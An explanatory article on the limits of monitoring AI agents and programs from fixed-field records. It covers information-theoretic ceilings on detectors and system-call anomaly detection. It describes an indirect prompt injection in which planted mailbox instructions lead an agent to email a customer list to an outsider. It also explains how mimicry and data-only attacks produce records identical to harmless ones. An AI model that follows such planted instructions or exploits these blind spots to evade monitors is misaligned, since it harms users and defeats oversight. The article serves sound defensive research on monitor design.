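# What monitors cannot see when agent actions are recorded in fixed fields

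## How an action becomes a record that a monitor reads

A monitor is a program, a model or a person that reads records of what software has done and decides whether to raise an alarm or block the action. A separate piece of software, the recorder, writes those records, usually by filling in a fixed schema, which is a list of fields chosen in advance, such as the time, the user, the name of the operation and the size of the reply. If the schema has no field for some detail of an action, the monitor cannot see that detail, even if it is important.

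The practice of monitoring recorded actions comes from computer security. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. An intrusion detection system is software that automates this. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) traces the research back to a report that James Anderson published for the US Air Force in 1972. In the early years, operators read through logs by hand. The first real-time system, which used rules written by experts, came in 1985.

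What a monitoring system can record depends largely on where it runs. A host-based system runs on the computer it monitors and has a detailed view of that computer's files and programs, but an attacker who takes over the computer can mislead the system or switch it off. A network-based system reads traffic from a separate device, which keeps it out of the attacker's reach but gives it little or no information about what happens inside the machines.

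Monitors use two main methods to decide what deserves an alarm. Misuse detection compares events with descriptions of known attacks, as antivirus software does. It raises relatively few false alarms but generally misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags large departures from it, so it can catch new attacks, but it raises more false alarms. If an attack is already under way while the system is learning, the system may treat that attack as normal from then on. According to Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues, misuse detection is the dominant method in practice.

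### Agents, tool calls and system calls

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as one or more generative AI models combined with "scaffolding software", the surrounding code that gives a model its tools. NIST limits its inquiry to agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which is largely why anyone would want to monitor them. The model only produces text. The scaffolding reads that text, runs the tool it specifies, and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step.

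A tool call is a request that contains the name of a function and its arguments, the values passed to it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard by which agents find and call external tools, gives a weather lookup as an example. The call has the name `get_weather` and one argument, the location New York. The reply has a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions, and a flag that shows whether an error occurred. The protocol lets the model find and invoke tools based on the context, so a human doesn't have to approve the choice of tool.

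At the level of the operating system, an agent's action is made up of much smaller units called system calls. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file, connect to another machine or start another program. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel", the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent instructed to find and fix a bug in a login module. This may turn into a series of `openat2` calls, which open files, and `execve` calls, which start first a compiler and then the tests. When the same researchers had an agent download and build a program, their tool captured 521 events from a single attack and merged them into 37 before analysing them.

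### The four steps from action to alarm

Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues divide every intrusion detection system into data collection, conversion to features (the attributes a detector works on) and a decision engine. Adding the action itself as the first step makes four steps, and information can be lost at any of them.

Some of what an action does never passes the point where it is recorded. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent calling a tool that runs a script. A monitor of tool calls might record only a successful "execute script" call, while a monitor of the operating system records a command-line process writing to a file, and neither record includes the script's purpose.

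Next, a recorder captures part of what passes. Linux has a built-in audit system whose log entries for system calls include fields named a0 to a3. These hold the first four arguments in hexadecimal notation, according to Red Hat's *Audit System Reference*. That sounds as if the arguments are safe. But a user who tried to decode the fields got gibberish, and Briggs (2019), in *Auditd SYSCALL argument decoding*, a mailing-list reply by a developer of the system, explained why. The numbers are pointers, meaning addresses in memory where the text stood at the time, and "we don't actually have the string value". The log entry in question was for an `execve` call, so it showed that a program had started and that the start succeeded, but its argument fields did not hold the program's name. (Linux can write the command line into a companion record. A monitor that receives only the system call entry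 goes without it.)

In the third step an encoding, a rule for turning the record into the fields or numbers that a detector reads, discards more. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, built one encoding that shows how drastic this can be. Zavrak's software had the full text of every call and reply. In its "metadata" mode it passed on only three things per call:

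- the tool's name
- the length of the reply, capped at 10,000 characters
- a hash of the arguments, which is a number computed from their text, here one of 10,000 possible values

The hash depends on the arguments but doesn't reflect their meaning. Two email addresses that differ by one letter usually get unrelated numbers, and two entirely different requests can get the same number. At best, a detector can recognise a number it has processed before. Zavrak's richer "content" mode encodes the text itself, but only the first 512 characters of each text.

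Finally, a detector scores the information that remains and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. A crude detector may lose information too, by ignoring a field that would have revealed the attack. This is the only loss that a better detector can repair, because the information is still in the detector's input. Repairing a loss in the encoding requires a new encoding, which an investigator can apply to old sessions if the recorder kept the text. If the recorder never saved the text, changing the recorder helps only with future actions. Capturing anything that passes no recorder requires putting a recorder in a new place.

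### One email in four kinds of record

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to send the firm's customer list to its accountant, Dana. In the harmless run, the agent opens the file `customers.csv`, searches the mailbox for Dana's address, and emails her the file. In the harmful run, the mailbox contains a message in which an outsider has planted instructions, and the agent follows them and sends the file to the outsider. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Both runs use the same tools in the same order and end with the same 12-character reply from the mail tool, "Message sent". The table shows what four kinds of record contain for each run.

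| Kind of record | File goes to Dana | File goes to the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The manager's request, the search results with Dana's address, every call and every reply | The same request, search results that include the planted instructions, every call and every reply |
| Tool call with arguments | `send_email`, Dana's address, `customers.csv` | `send_email`, an unfamiliar address, `customers.csv` |
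| Tool name with length | `send_email`, 12 | `send_email`, 12 |
| Operating system and network events | `customers.csv` opened, connection to the mail server, about 2 megabytes sent | `customers.csv` opened, connection to the mail server, about 2 megabytes sent |

A reader of the full transcript is in the best position, because it contains both the planted instructions and the mismatch between the person the manager named and the address the agent used. But this reader cannot establish what happened after the mail tool replied. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the AI company Anthropic, separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent may finish by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the reply "Message sent" does not show whether the email arrived, or whether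 a forwarding rule on the mail server copied it to somebody else.

A reader who has only the tool call and its arguments can see which file went to which address, and could notice that the address is unfamiliar. Firms write to new addresses every day, so whether this is a problem depends on what the manager asked for, and the record does not include that request.

From the name and the length, a reader can learn that the agent sent an email and got a short reply, but not who received the email or what was attached. The two runs therefore have identical records for the step that did the damage. This is a collision, which means that a harmless action and a harmful one receive the same record. Records of earlier steps might still differ a little, since the planted text makes the search results longer, but search results vary in length anyway.

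Operating system and network events are better than the transcript in one respect, because they show which files the agent's programs actually opened, including any that a script opened without a separate tool call. But the email travels over an encrypted connection to the same mail server in both runs, so a reader could tell that data roughly the size of the customer list was sent out, but not to whom. If the mail tool runs on another company's computer, the events on the firm's own machine show only a connection to that company. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a monitor at this level cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing a malicious one. Their system therefore captures the model's messages along with the system calls and matches them up.

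### Three kinds of lost information

The email example involves three separate kinds of loss, which call for different remedies.

One thing the record loses is the meaning of the arguments. The call contained an address and a file name, but the record replaces them with a hash, a length or a memory pointer. Recording the text of the arguments would preserve them.

The record also leaves out an action's side effects, which are the changes it makes in the world beyond the value it returns, such as the copies of emails that a forwarding rule sends. Keeping the full text of the call would not help, because the text does not contain the side effect. Somebody has to check the mail server or the database afterwards.

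The last is the action's environmental context, the set of circumstances that make it harmful. These are the request behind the action, where its data came from, and the state of the system it touches. If the manager had asked only for a summary of Dana's latest message and the agent had sent Dana the customer list anyway, the call would have the same arguments and side effects as in the harmless run, and only the request would differ.

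### How researchers score a detector

Most of the evidence on these losses is reported using a few standard measures. For example, a detector might score nine sessions between 0 and 1. The four attacks get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless sessions get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, three of the four attacks raise an alarm, so the true positive rate is 75%. One of the five harmless sessions also raises an alarm, so the false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the fourth attack would also cause a second false alarm.

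AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A tie counts as half a pair, which matters for collisions because a detector has to give identical inputs the same score.

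The measure can also reveal a loss in the last step. Zavrak gave the same encoded text to several detectors. A neural network that also received the links between calls reached an AUROC of 0.917, while a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975 without those links. The network therefore made poorer use of information that was already in its input.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a simple detector based on which tools an agent called, along with counts and lengths, but none of the text. Its AUROC was 0.879, its true positive rate 77.1% and its false positive rate 19.2%. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions are attacks, the detector catches about 15 of them and also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions,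 which is about 12 false alarms for every real one.

The false positive rate depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions meant to be hard to tell from attacks. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that, at the same 2% attack rate, about one alarm in nine would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and one in 26 if all were hard negatives.

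## Why a missing field limits every detector

No detector can recover information that the recorder or the encoding has dropped, whether the detector is a list of rules, a neural network or a person reading logs.

An encoding is a function f that assigns a record f(x) to every action x. An action here includes everything that bears on whether it is harmful, such as the request behind it. A collision is a harmless action a and a harmful action b for which f(a) = f(b). A monitor that reads only records is a function M that returns "alarm" or "no alarm" for each record. In a collision, M(f(a)) = M(f(b)), so the monitor either misses the harmful action or raises a false alarm on the harmless one, however capable it is.

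Making M's decisions random doesn't help it distinguish a from b, because it would raise an alarm on each with equal probability. Storing earlier records helps in some cases. Here a and b stand for whole sessions and f(a) for a whole sequence of records, and two sequences may differ even if they end in the same record. But M still can't distinguish sessions with identical sequences. Checking another source, such as the mail server's own log, can also work, but only because the log adds to what M reads, which in effect changes f.

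*From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a paper on agents that act on someone's behalf, uses the same argument to prove a theorem. Suppose an enforcement system emits the same signal for a permitted course of action and a forbidden one. No function can determine from that signal whether the behaviour was permitted, because it would have to return both yes and no for the same input. The result extends to signals with any finite number of values, unless the signal encodes how far the behaviour is from what was permissible.

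### An email log with more and more fields

Most encodings produce partial overlap, in which some records are common among harmful actions and rare among harmless ones but occur in both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm's agents send 1,000 emails, of which 10 are harmful. At first the record contains only "email sent". The firm then adds a size class, which marks 10% of the harmless emails and 40% of the harmful ones as large. Finally, it adds whether the recipient is external, which is true of 2% of the harmless emails and 90% of the harmful ones.

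| Contents of the record | Alarm rule | Harmful emails caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | True positive rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Email sent" | A random tenth of all emails | 1 on average | 99 on average | 0 |
| Also the size class | Large emails | 4 | 99 | 0.30 |
| Also whether the recipient is external | External recipients | 9 | about 20 | 0.88 |

No detector can do better than guessing when it has only the least informative record. Changing a detector's rule can change how many emails it flags, but the detector still flags the same share of harmful emails as of harmless ones.

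The last column has a ceiling that depends only on the record. Any alarm rule amounts to a set of records that trigger an alarm. Its true positive rate is the share of harmful actions whose records fall in that set, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless actions whose records do. To make the difference as large as possible, the set should contain exactly those records that are more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones. That largest difference is the total variation distance, TV, between the two distributions of records. So for every alarm rule:

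true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In the textbook *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove the equivalent result for errors, that the miss rate plus the false positive rate is at least 1 − TV. For example, the size class rule misses 60% of harmful emails and flags 10% of harmless ones. The sum is 0.7, and no other rule that reads only the size class has a lower sum.

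Examining several emails together can improve detection if the record shows some difference between harmless and hostile ones. Suppose the firm groups its emails by account, each account is either entirely harmless or entirely hostile, and the sizes of an account's emails are independent of one another. An alarm on any account with at least three large emails in ten would catch 83% of the hostile accounts and flag 7% of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.76, compared with 0.30 for a single email. If the record contains only "email sent", a detector can do no better with ten thousand emails than with one.

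### No later step restores the information

Information theory gives a more general version of the argument. Let X be the truth about an event, harmless or harmful, let Z be its record, and let Y be the monitor's verdict. The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain somebody is about X before reading anything. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the amount by which the record reduces that uncertainty on average. If the verdict depends on the truth only through the record, the data processing inequality holds:

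I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)

Processing a record cannot increase the information it contains about whether the event was harmful, nor can it increase the total variation distance between the distributions of records for harmful and harmless events. Each further step of hashing, truncating or summarising therefore lowers the ceiling on detector performance or leaves it unchanged.

A short record can still be a good one. Polyanskiy and Wu also describe when the two sides of the inequality are equal. For example, to estimate a coin's bias from a hundred independent tosses, one needs only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Likewise, a monitoring record could discard nearly all of an action and lose nothing relevant. But somebody has to know in advance which details are relevant, and that is hard for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

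Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested how language models acting as monitors perform near the ceiling, which they cannot exceed. In the test, an assistant serves several customers and gives one of them a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the detail belongs to that customer or leaked from another. Xu drew both customers' details from the same pool and assigned them by a fair coin, so clean and leaking exchanges had identical distributions and TV was exactly 0. All nine models performed at chance.

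Telling the models to reason harder made no difference. Xu asked them to imagine running the same request again with the other customer's data changed, and then to compare the two replies. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases let through) was 50.4%. The imagined reply matched the real one 1.2% of the time. When Xu actually ran the request again and gave the models the second reply with the same comparison rule, balanced accuracy rose to 90.0%. The real reply gave the models new data, which they could not get by imagining a reply from the first record.

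### Separating the record's loss from the detector's

A poor result alone doesn't show whether the problem is in the record or the detector. Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006) proposed a way to tell in *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*. They define a system's detection capability as I(X;Y)/H(X), the fraction of the original uncertainty that its alarms remove. A perfect system scores 1, and one whose alarms are unrelated to attacks scores 0. In the email example, the alarm on large emails scores about 0.05 and the alarm on external recipients about 0.54.

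They then split this number in two. Feature representation capability, I(X;Z)/H(X), is the fraction of the uncertainty that a perfect reader of the records could remove. Classification loss is the part of it that the actual detector fails to use. The relation between them is a subtraction:

detection capability = representation capability − classification loss

Suppose size and recipient are independent among the harmless emails, and also among the harmful ones. Then a record with both fields has a representation capability of about 0.58. The rule that alarms on external recipients ignores size, so its classification loss is about 0.04.

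To measure representation capability in practice, Gu and colleagues sort records into three groups: those that only harmless events produce, those that only attacks produce, and "undistinguishable" ones, the collisions, that both produce. This grouping is convenient but too crude for the theory. Every record in the email example is undistinguishable, since some harmless emails are large and external and some harmful ones are small and internal. The grouped measure would therefore be 0, although a simple rule reaches 0.54. Calculating the ceiling reliably requires the full records, including how often each kind of event produces them.

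The team's experiment is still informative despite that reservation. They used a public set of network connection records, each with 41 features, from a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. About 80% of the test records were attacks, so they duplicated the harmless ones 4,000 times to reduce attacks to about one record in a thousand. Representation capability was 0.964, while the detection capability of three standard classifiers was 0.376, 0.426 and 0.564, so the detectors lost far more information than the records did. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised this data set, and they present the figures as a demonstration of the method.

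All the collisions behind the small loss in the records involved one type of attack, and 7,593 of its 7,741 records had the same features as some harmless connection. A detector using those features could barely distinguish that attack from harmless traffic, but the overall score barely changed because the attack made up only about 3% of the total. As a simple remedy, Gu and colleagues suggest adding a field for whether the connection uses SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment.

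Xu found the same mixture of losses in language models. In another version of the test, the leaked detail was of the wrong kind for the field, such as a blood type in place of an address, so TV was 1. A 20-line program scored 100% on this version, while the nine models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised their average in a matched comparison from 58.9% to 83.8%, but left them at chance in the version where TV was 0. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current ones may use more of the signal when there is one, but they have no advantage when TV is 0 because there is no signal to use.

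### Rare attacks make a coarse record costlier

Neither TV nor the two error rates depend on how common attacks are, but the number of false alarms per attack caught does. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a hypothetical office with a few dozen users. Its computers produce 1,000,000 audit records a day, which Axelsson groups into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of the events are intrusions. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is:

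P(intrusion | alarm) = P(I) × TPR / (P(I) × TPR + (1 − P(I)) × FPR)

Here P(I) is the share of events that are intrusions, 2 in 100,000, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, the false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the office gets about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson expects that everyone would then ignore them. Axelsson admits that the assumed numbers are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the details. There were also no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer tolerates, only studies of operators in settings such as power stations.

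When an intrusion and some harmless events leave the same record, even a more accurate classifier can't tell them apart, so any detector that catches the intrusion has a minimum false positive rate. If an intrusion in Axelsson's example office has the same record as one harmless event in a thousand, any rule that catches it also flags about 100 harmless events a day.

By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the number of true alarms per false alarm equals the ratio of harmful to harmless events multiplied by TPR/FPR. The record limits TPR/FPR, because no rule can achieve a higher ratio than one that flags only the most incriminating record. In the email example, this maximum is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the size class alone and 0.9/0.02 = 45 for the recipient alone. If 10 in 1,000 emails are harmful, about 1 in 26 alarms on size is real, compared with nearly 1 in 3 alarms on external recipients.

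Suppose the 10 harmful emails are hidden among 100,000 emails instead of the original 1,000. An alarm on large emails still catches 4 but raises about 10,000 false alarms, while an alarm on external recipients catches 9 and raises about 2,000. Leaving out the recipient field still means missing 5 more attacks, but the number of extra false alarms rises from about 80 to about 8,000.

The value of a new field also depends on which error it reduces. In *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues calculated a detection capability of 0.14 for a system with a 10% miss rate and a 10% false positive rate, where one event in 100,000 is an attack. Cutting misses to 1% raised it to 0.18, while cutting false positives to 1% instead raised it to 0.31. So when attacks are rare, the most valuable fields are often those that help a detector recognize harmless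 events.

Published tests of agent monitors rarely show any of this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read traces of agents' actions. In the test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. An encoding with many collisions can look adequate under those conditions.

### When another field helps, and when it doesn't

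Adding a field can't lower the ceiling, since a detector can ignore it. But the ceiling rises only if the field distinguishes harmful from harmless actions that previously looked alike. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, a set of 28 features had the same measured representation capability, 0.964, as the full set of 41. Although the 13 omitted features described the content of connections, they resolved none of the remaining collisions.

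Raising the limit on what a detector could achieve doesn't guarantee a better detector. Gu and colleagues added 19 features to a different set of 22 and kept the same decision-tree method. Representation capability rose from 0.809 to 0.964, but detection capability rose only from 0.400 to 0.426. The detector may have overfitted, learning accidental patterns from the extra features that don't recur in new data. Unfamiliar values can also cause problems. Abbasi and colleagues found that the ranking of their detectors reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls in a test used tools known from training, because the unknown names led to inputs that training had not covered. Still, the content missing from records of agents' tool calls often contains information useful for detection, and Zavrak judged detection from metadata alone insufficient.

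Some detectors lack the background knowledge to use a field. Xu built a case in which the leaked value was always one particular entry from the normal pool of values. The total variation distance was 1, so perfect detection was possible in principle. But an arbitrary choice in Xu's software determined which entry it was, so a monitor with only general knowledge of what addresses look like could not use this pattern to detect the leak.

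A fixed rule can even become less accurate when it reads more. Xu considers a monitor that runs a request twice and raises an alarm if any of the parts it compares have changed. If those parts reveal a share P of all leaks, and a new part would reveal a further share p but change harmlessly with probability q, adding the new part improves balanced accuracy only if p(1 − q)/q is greater than P. For instance, if the new part reveals 10% of leaks and changes harmlessly 30% of the time, p(1 − q)/q is about 0.23, so adding it lowers balanced accuracy whenever the existing parts already reveal more than about 23% of leaks. The new part contains useful information, but the rule cannot discount its harmless changes. Extra fields also have drawbacks outside the detector, such as using more storage and reducing privacy.

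### Average accuracy and an adversary's choice

Total variation distance and detection capability are both averages over some mix of harmful actions, usually the mix in a test set. In the email example, one of the 10 harmful emails goes to an internal recipient, as do about 970 of the harmless ones. The 90% detection rate holds as long as harmful emails keep that mix. But an adversary chooses which actions to take and may not follow the test set's mix, in which case the measured rate overstates the protection.

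Whether a collision exists is therefore a separate question from how often it occurs. Xu notes that harmful and harmless behaviour can differ statistically, and so be detectable on average, even if no single record proves that anything went wrong. Average performance is the relevant measure for accidents and for attackers who don't adapt, but a better guide against those who do is the monitor's performance on the harmful actions whose records most resemble ordinary ones. Gu and colleagues offer a cautious version of their measure that takes the worst value over a range of possible attack and error rates. This allows for mistakes in estimating those rates, but their framework doesn't cover attacks on the detector itself.

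## System calls recorded without arguments or calling context

A system call has a name, such as `open`, and usually some arguments, such as the path of a file and whether the program wants to read or change it. It also has a calling context, which is the place in the program that made the call. The best-known early detectors that learned from system calls used only the names and their order. Other researchers later added the missing fields one at a time, so their results give fairly direct evidence of how much each field helps detection.

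### How the arguments dropped out

Early anomaly detection mostly learned the habits of users, such as when they logged in and which files they opened. These habits change suddenly, so researchers turned to programs, which behave more consistently. In 1994 Ko, Fink and Levitt described the normal behaviour of Unix programs in handwritten specifications, which listed the permitted system calls and their arguments. Writing such a specification takes detailed knowledge of the program, and the writer can make mistakes.

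Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, replaced the specification with examples of a program's normal use. They recorded the program's system calls, stored short patterns of them, and then looked for patterns they had not stored. They left out the arguments, the timing of the calls and everything the program did between calls. They knew that some intrusions might be visible only in those details, but wanted "to see how far we can go with the simple assumption".

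The team had good reason to expect that monitoring the order of system calls would work. A program has to make system calls to damage the system, and because its code rarely changes, the calls tend to come in the same local order. The team monitored only privileged programs, which run with the administrator's rights, because these can do the most damage and each performs a narrow range of tasks.

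Names alone were also easier to collect. In *system call tracing/auditing?*, a team member's message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Somayaji (1996) asked for a way to record a program's calls on a heavily loaded production machine. Somayaji needed the relative order of the calls, but wrote, "I do not need (most) of the arguments". The existing tool, `strace`, was slow and sometimes froze or crashed the program it was tracing. One of Somayaji's ideas was for the kernel to write records to its log in batches, once every 100 calls. Somayaji gave no reason for leaving out the arguments, but a call's name fits in a byte or two, while a file path can take dozens.

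### Sliding a window over the calls

Suppose a small program reads its settings from one file and writes a report to another. A normal run consists of six calls: `open`, `read`, `close`, `open`, `write`, `close`. To learn this behaviour, the detector slides a window of three calls along the sequence and stores each distinct pattern it finds:

- `open`, `read`, `close`
- `read`, `close`, `open`
- `close`, `open`, `write`
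- `open`, `write`, `close`

To check a new run, the detector slides the same window along it and counts the patterns that are not in the store. The table shows the count for a normal run and two attacks.

| What happens | Recorded calls | Patterns not in the store |
|---|---|---|
| The program writes its report | `open`, `read`, `close`, `open`, `write`, `close` | 0 of 4 |
| An attacker's code starts another program | `open`, `read`, `close`, `execve`, `open`, `write`, `close` | 3 of 5 |
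| An attacker changes the report's file name, so the program overwrites the password file | `open`, `read`, `close`, `open`, `write`, `close` | 0 of 4 |

The first attack stands out because every window containing `execve` is new. The second attack produces the same record as the normal run because only the path differs, and the record has no field for it.

*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) used this version of the method, with windows of ten calls. The 1996 version stored pairs instead. For each call, it listed which calls had followed one place later, two places later and so on. By that count, 5 of the 11 pairs in the first attack are new.

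The 1998 version also measures how strange a new pattern is by counting the positions where it differs from the closest stored pattern. In the example, `read`, `close`, `execve` differs from a stored pattern in one position, while `close`, `execve`, `open` differs from every stored pattern in at least two. The detector divides the largest count in the run by the window length, which gives 2/3 here. Unlike a percentage of mismatches, this score doesn't shrink when a short attack occurs in a very long run.

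### What the order of calls revealed

The main test program was sendmail, which sends and receives email. The researchers ran it on 112 test messages, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the 1998 store needed only 1,318 patterns of ten calls, or about 9 kilobytes. Programs such as `ls` and `ftp` looked clearly different. With windows of six calls, 5% to 32% of their patterns didn't match sendmail's.

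Forrest and colleagues then ran three attacks on sendmail and one on the printing program `lpr`. With the same window length, most runs produced mismatches of 1.4% to 4.2%. The exception was an attack through an old mail alias called "decode", which produced 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts kept forwarding a message to each other, produced 1.8%, more than the decode attack and one run of another attack. The team did not set an alarm threshold, but no threshold on this percentage could have caught every sendmail attack without also flagging the fault.

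In 1998 Hofmeyr and colleagues reported that five successful attacks, including one on a file transfer program, all produced patterns that did not match normal ones. In most of the attacks, the strangest pattern differed from the closest normal one in five to seven of its ten positions. In the weakest run of the decode attack, it differed in only two.

To measure false alarms, the team recorded 2,766 `lpr` print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks. After learning from 700 jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Learning from 1,400 jobs halved the rate. Some alarms came from real faults, such as a full disk, which an administrator would want to know about. However, the researchers had set the threshold just low enough to catch the one `lpr` attack they had, so catching a subtler attack might require a lower threshold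 that raises many more false alarms.

They preferred missed attacks to false alarms, reasoning that other defences can catch what one detector misses. For example, if three independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three, whereas their false alarms add up. This calculation doesn't apply to layers that all read the same record, because those layers aren't independent.

While choosing their test messages, the researchers varied the content, subject line, sender and recipient, and noticed little or no effect on the patterns of calls. This is one reason the store could be so small. It also means that if sendmail had delivered the customer list in the earlier example, its call names would probably have been much the same whether the list went to Dana or to the outsider.

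### Attacks that keep the usual order

Both papers describe attacks that the method would miss. In a race condition attack, an intruder takes a file after a privileged program creates it but before the program restricts access to it. The program makes its normal calls unless it runs into an unusual error. An intruder who logs in with somebody else's password may also leave every privileged program running normally.

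Later researchers concentrated on two broader classes of attack. In a mimicry attack, the attacker's code does harm while producing a sequence of calls that the detector accepts as normal. In a data-only attack, also called a data modification attack, the program runs its own code in its usual order, and the attacker changes only the values it works with.

The file name in the table above is an example of a data-only attack. Mutz, Robertson and colleagues, in *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls*, describe a similar case, in which a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens it. If the stored file name changes between the two steps, the program writes to a file it never checked, but the type and order of its calls stay the same.

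### Models of the arguments

Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, responded by learning what normal arguments look like. Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, published a fuller version in 2006. Their detector ignores the order of calls. For each type of call in each program, it learns up to four properties of the arguments:

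- **Length.** If the strings seen in training have mean length μ and variance σ², a longer string of length l gets the score σ²/(l − μ)². This is an upper limit on the probability of such a large deviation. With a mean of 20 characters and a standard deviation of 5, a path of 30 characters scores 0.25 and one of 400 characters scores about 0.0002.
- **Characters.** The detector compares how unevenly the characters are distributed, without regard to which characters they are. A long run of one repeated character stands out.
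- **Structure.** The detector reduces each string to its general form. For example, `/etc/passwd` becomes slash, lower-case letters, slash, lower-case letters.
- **Allowed values.** Some arguments, such as user numbers and file modes, take only a few values, and the detector flags any others.

A Bayesian network, a model of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, combines the scores. For example, it gives less weight to the character score when a string is short, because a distribution is hard to estimate from a few characters. Adding up the scores instead produced about twice as many false alarms when both methods caught every attack.

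Mutz and colleagues compared their detector, which models system call arguments, with the sequence-based method of Forrest and colleagues. They used test data that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1999, which contained 25 attacks on four programs. The argument models caught all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms, while the sequence method missed three attacks and raised 208 false alarms. The missed attacks were on two small utilities, `eject` and `fdformat`, and involved abnormally long arguments.

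The result shows that the arguments contained useful information that the system call names lacked, but it is a weak test of the four models. Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero found in *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis* that a simple script could catch all the attacks of this kind in the data with no false alarms by flagging any argument longer than 500 characters.

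Mutz and colleagues also tested the detector in a small server environment, where it caught all three of their attacks. Other researchers had adapted one of them for mimicry. The detector flagged 86 of that attack's calls, mostly because the arguments contained binary data, and it would have flagged them in any order because it scores each call separately. On the group's own email server, the detector raised 15 false alarms in five days, from about 496,000 calls.

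The detector added modest overhead. A file server making about 210 monitored calls a second did not slow noticeably, although the network was the bottleneck in that test. In an artificial benchmark with about 3,000 calls a second, processor load rose from about 40% to 58%. The detector used between 5 and 6 megabytes of memory in each of two tests.

According to Mutz and colleagues, an attack can be detected only if it affects the arguments of system calls and makes them differ substantially from normal ones. The 2003 system was also limited to 22 of Linux's more than 280 system calls, according to Maggi and colleagues. Their list includes calls that open, rename and delete files, but none that reads or writes file data or connects to another machine. A harmful change to the contents of a file that the program normally opens would therefore not alter the monitored arguments.

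A recorded argument can still lose its meaning when it is encoded. Maggi and colleagues point out that the structure model can't distinguish `/tmp/tempfilename`, a temporary file, from `/etc/shadow`, which holds the system's encrypted passwords, because both consist of a slash, lower-case letters, another slash and more lower-case letters. When they re-ran the released software without the structure model, it caught as many attacks and false alarms fell from 12 to 9. Much as in Xu's analysis of monitors that compare two runs, the detector did better without evidence it couldn't use properly. Kruegel and colleagues had reported 39 false alarms on the same data, a gap that Maggi and colleagues suggest may be due to different versions, settings or ways of counting.

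### Grouping similar calls and restoring their order

A program may use the same call for very different purposes, such as using `open` to load a shared library and then to read a user's document. In the Lincoln Laboratory data, `open` made up 86% to 96% of the recorded calls of six programs. If a detector learns one profile for all `open` calls, that profile has to be broad enough to accept every use.

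Maggi and colleagues therefore grouped calls with similar arguments. They defined the distance between two calls as the sum of the distances between their arguments. For file paths, the distance depends on how deep the file is in the directory tree. With their example settings, `/usr/lib/libc.so` and `/etc/passwd` are 6 apart, while two libraries in the same directory are 0 apart. The software keeps merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are far enough apart or few enough.

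The detector then models the order of calls with a Markov chain, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Each state is a group of calls instead of a call name, so the detector can learn, for example, that a program normally opens a library and then a settings file, even though both calls are named `open`. It raises an alarm if either a single call or the sequence so far is less probable than anything in training, subject to an adjustable tolerance.

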